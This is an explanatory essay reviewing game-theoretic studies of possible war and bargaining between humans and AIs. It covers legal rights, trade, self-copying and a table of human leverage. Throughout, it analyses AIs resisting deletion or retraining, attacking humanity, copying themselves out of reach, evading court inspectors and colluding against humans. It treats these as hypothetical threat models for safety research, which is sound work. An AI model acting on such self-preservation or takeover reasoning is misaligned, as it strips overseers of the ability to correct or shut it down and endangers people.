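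Power could shift further and more abruptly between humans and AIs than between states, because AI capabilities grow with computing power, sometimes appear suddenly, and may grow faster once AIs improve themselves. Goldstein points out that agreements on some likely subjects of negotiation would themselves shift power. Agreeing to an off-switch would weaken the AIs, while letting AIs improve themselves would make humans relatively weaker, though a limited right to self-improvement would shift power less. Either agreement would change each side's ability to demand a new one.

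If a war did start, it might also be harder to limit. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side limits itself, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by limiting itself only if it is at least 50% sure that the other will too.

Human armies gain this confidence partly from *focal points*, obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognize. These can be rivers, borders, or the lines between soldiers and civilians and between nuclear and other weapons. Focal points work best when both sides have something similar to lose. An army may spare enemy cities to protect its own, but AIs might have no cities or civilians to protect. Their data centres might also be inside human cities, where humans couldn't attack them without killing their own people.

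Goldstein's analysis gives good reasons to think that bargaining between humans and AIs would be harder than bargaining between states, but no estimate of how likely war is. It also mostly treats AIs as one side. If AIs vary in strength and goals, some may fight for humans, which could deter the others but would make the result even harder to predict.

His suggested remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and separating military AIs from civilian ones. He also suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. A territory might help limit a war, but it would also give the AIs a base for building up their power, so it has the same problem as a bargain over self-improvement.

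### Could legal rights make peace pay?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law pushes humans and AIs toward conflict. A company owns its AI and can delete or retrain it at will. An AI whose goals differ from the company's has reason to resist, and the authorities would take the company's side. In their example below, "attack" covers everything from retraining an AI to destroying humanity.

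| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening AIs with harsher penalties wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

Salib and Goldstein show that a law against deleting AIs would be a fragile solution. Under the law, humans would still make AIs work for them, but would treat them well enough that the AIs got 1,500 from obeying instead of 1,000 from rebelling, while humans got 3,500. But if a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans couldn't give the AIs the 1,000 they need and still keep the 3,000 that humans could get by leaving the AIs alone. Humans would also gain by repealing the law later, so AIs might not trust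 it.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and sue if the buyer didn't provide it. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since the loser couldn't go to court to enforce it. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful attack.

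In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) makes a similar proposal for a slightly different reason. He argues that AIs will have less reason to deceive people or escape if they can pursue their goals openly and legally.

Whether trade is worth more than an attack depends on how much the AI cares about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of their simple model, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth over 0.06% less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth less than 5,000. With one exchange a day, the AI would have to value next year at least 80% as much as this year. The same limit applies to the risk that trade will end, which has to stay below about 1 in 1,667 per exchange. Bigger exchanges, or many at once, would make the condition easier to meet, but an AI that expected to outgrow its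 need for humans within a few years might not meet it.

A very patient AI also loses less from the destruction a war causes. Suppose a war would set an AI back 50 years but leave it in control of everything afterwards. If the AI valued each year 1% less than the one before, the delay would reduce the value of that control by about 39%. If it valued each year only 0.01% less, the reduction would be 0.5%. Patience therefore protects humans only if peaceful trade remains valuable to the AI for a very long time.

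Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because a side under attack gets 1,000 by fighting and 0 by continuing to trade. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each must be at least 50% sure that the other wants peace. If it is worth 10,000, about 17% is enough. Legal rights could therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, which is easier to solve.

There is some evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, the people had fairly similar abilities and had things to sell one another. But Salib and Goldstein also note that the Portuguese Inquisition pursued wealthy Jewish merchants because it could take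 their assets. Owning property without the power to defend it can attract attackers, and humans could be in that position among stronger AIs.

### AIs that copy or improve themselves

Salib and Goldstein expect humans to have something to sell even after AIs surpass them at every task, because an AI's time may be too valuable to spend on simple work. Suppose an AI earns $100 an hour from research and could do a repair in one hour that takes a person ten. It gains by hiring the person if the whole job costs less than $100, which is $10 an hour. But if it can run another copy of itself in a robot for $1 an hour, it will pay the person at most $1 for the job. That is $0.10 an hour, which may not buy enough food to live on.

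Copying also weakens the hope that AIs will restrain one another. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player partly because copies with the same goals may act as a single decision-maker. A million such copies wouldn't restrain one another as Barnett expects a million competitors to. Barnett answers that copies may care about themselves more than about each other, and that developers will train different versions for different work. Both points seem plausible, but humans would rely on rivalry between systems that might find it unusually easy to trust each other.

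Self-improvement is a more serious problem for the proposal. An AI that owned property could buy computing power and use it to become so strong that it no longer needed to trade or avoid war. Some critics would therefore withhold property rights until developers can show that an AI is aligned. Salib and Goldstein reply that AIs with property have something to lose, so courts could fine them for dangerous attempts to increase their own power.

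The courts would have to catch nearly every attempt, though. If AIs made 1,000 attempts and inspectors had a 99.9% chance of catching each one, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. Other AIs might help, since none would want a rival to pull far ahead. But this would protect humans only if those AIs stopped the rival instead of joining it.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal, like Goldstein's analysis of war, might not apply to AIs much stronger than humans. A fast change could cause trouble even before AIs became that strong. If AIs gained 95% of all wealth within a few years but had no vote, governments would be tempted to tax it away, and AIs that expected this might act first.

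### Bees, cats and plankton

A large gap in power between animals doesn't always end in disaster. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, which the wolves could easily eat. The wolves seem to catch rodents more easily near the monkeys, and may keep other predators away. Large fish let small cleaner fish feed inside their mouths. People could probably wipe out bees, but protect them because they pollinate crops.

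In these cases the weaker animals offer something that the stronger ones can't easily get elsewhere. Horses did too, until cars and tractors replaced them and the number of horses fell steeply. Humans who depended on being useful to AIs would face the same risk each time the AIs learned to do another job for themselves.

Usefulness doesn't guarantee good treatment either. People keep huge numbers of chickens and pigs, many of them in factory farms where they suffer badly, and Salib and Goldstein note that consumers will pay little to prevent it. Pet cats do much better, with free food and medical care, but they have no say in whether their owners neuter them. If AIs kept humans as people keep cats, humans might survive comfortably but on terms that were far from fair.

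One argument for optimism is that people ignore or avoid far more species than they destroy, so AIs will probably ignore or avoid humans too. Swimmers, for example, usually avoid jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them, and hardly anybody thinks about plankton. More capability makes it easier to destroy a weaker species, but also easier to avoid it or work with it.

This count of species is weak evidence because many of them don't compete with people for anything. Rainforest animals die when people want their habitat, even though few people wish them harm. The important question is whether AIs would want what humans need. A large enough population of AIs might, for example, give off enough waste heat to make the Earth too warm for people, without intending to hurt anyone.

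Humans have an advantage over most animals because they can negotiate. People don't hire ants to inspect narrow pipes, perhaps mainly because they can't explain the job to the ants or agree on a price. AIs can already talk to humans, so the two could find many more opportunities to trade. But communication helps only if humans have something to offer or can make a believable threat.

### What humans would need to hold

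| What might restrain the AIs | What humans would need | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that humans can do | Weapons or off-switches that would still work after an AI attacked | AIs build defences or copy themselves out of reach |
| Help that humans can withhold | Control of something AIs want and can't replace, such as chip factories | AIs learn to make it |
| Stronger AIs that punish | Superiors that know how weaker AIs treat humans and care about it | One AI becomes too strong for anyone to punish |
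| Rival AIs | Enough power that losing humans would leave one of the rivals exposed | The rivals make a binding deal with each other |
| Fear of an unknown stronger agent | AIs that think such an agent may exist and would reward mercy | The AIs become confident that they are the strongest |
| Law and trade | Goods or skills worth buying, and courts that powerful AIs obey | Copies do the work for less, or AIs ignore the courts |
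| Kindness | AIs that care about humans and are strong enough to protect them | Other AIs defeat them, or their values change |

Humans would also have to act together to use some of these sources of leverage. Suppose AIs need chips, and each of three companies can make enough for all the AIs. The companies could all refuse to sell unless the AIs protect humanity, but if one accepts a generous private offer, the other two lose their leverage.
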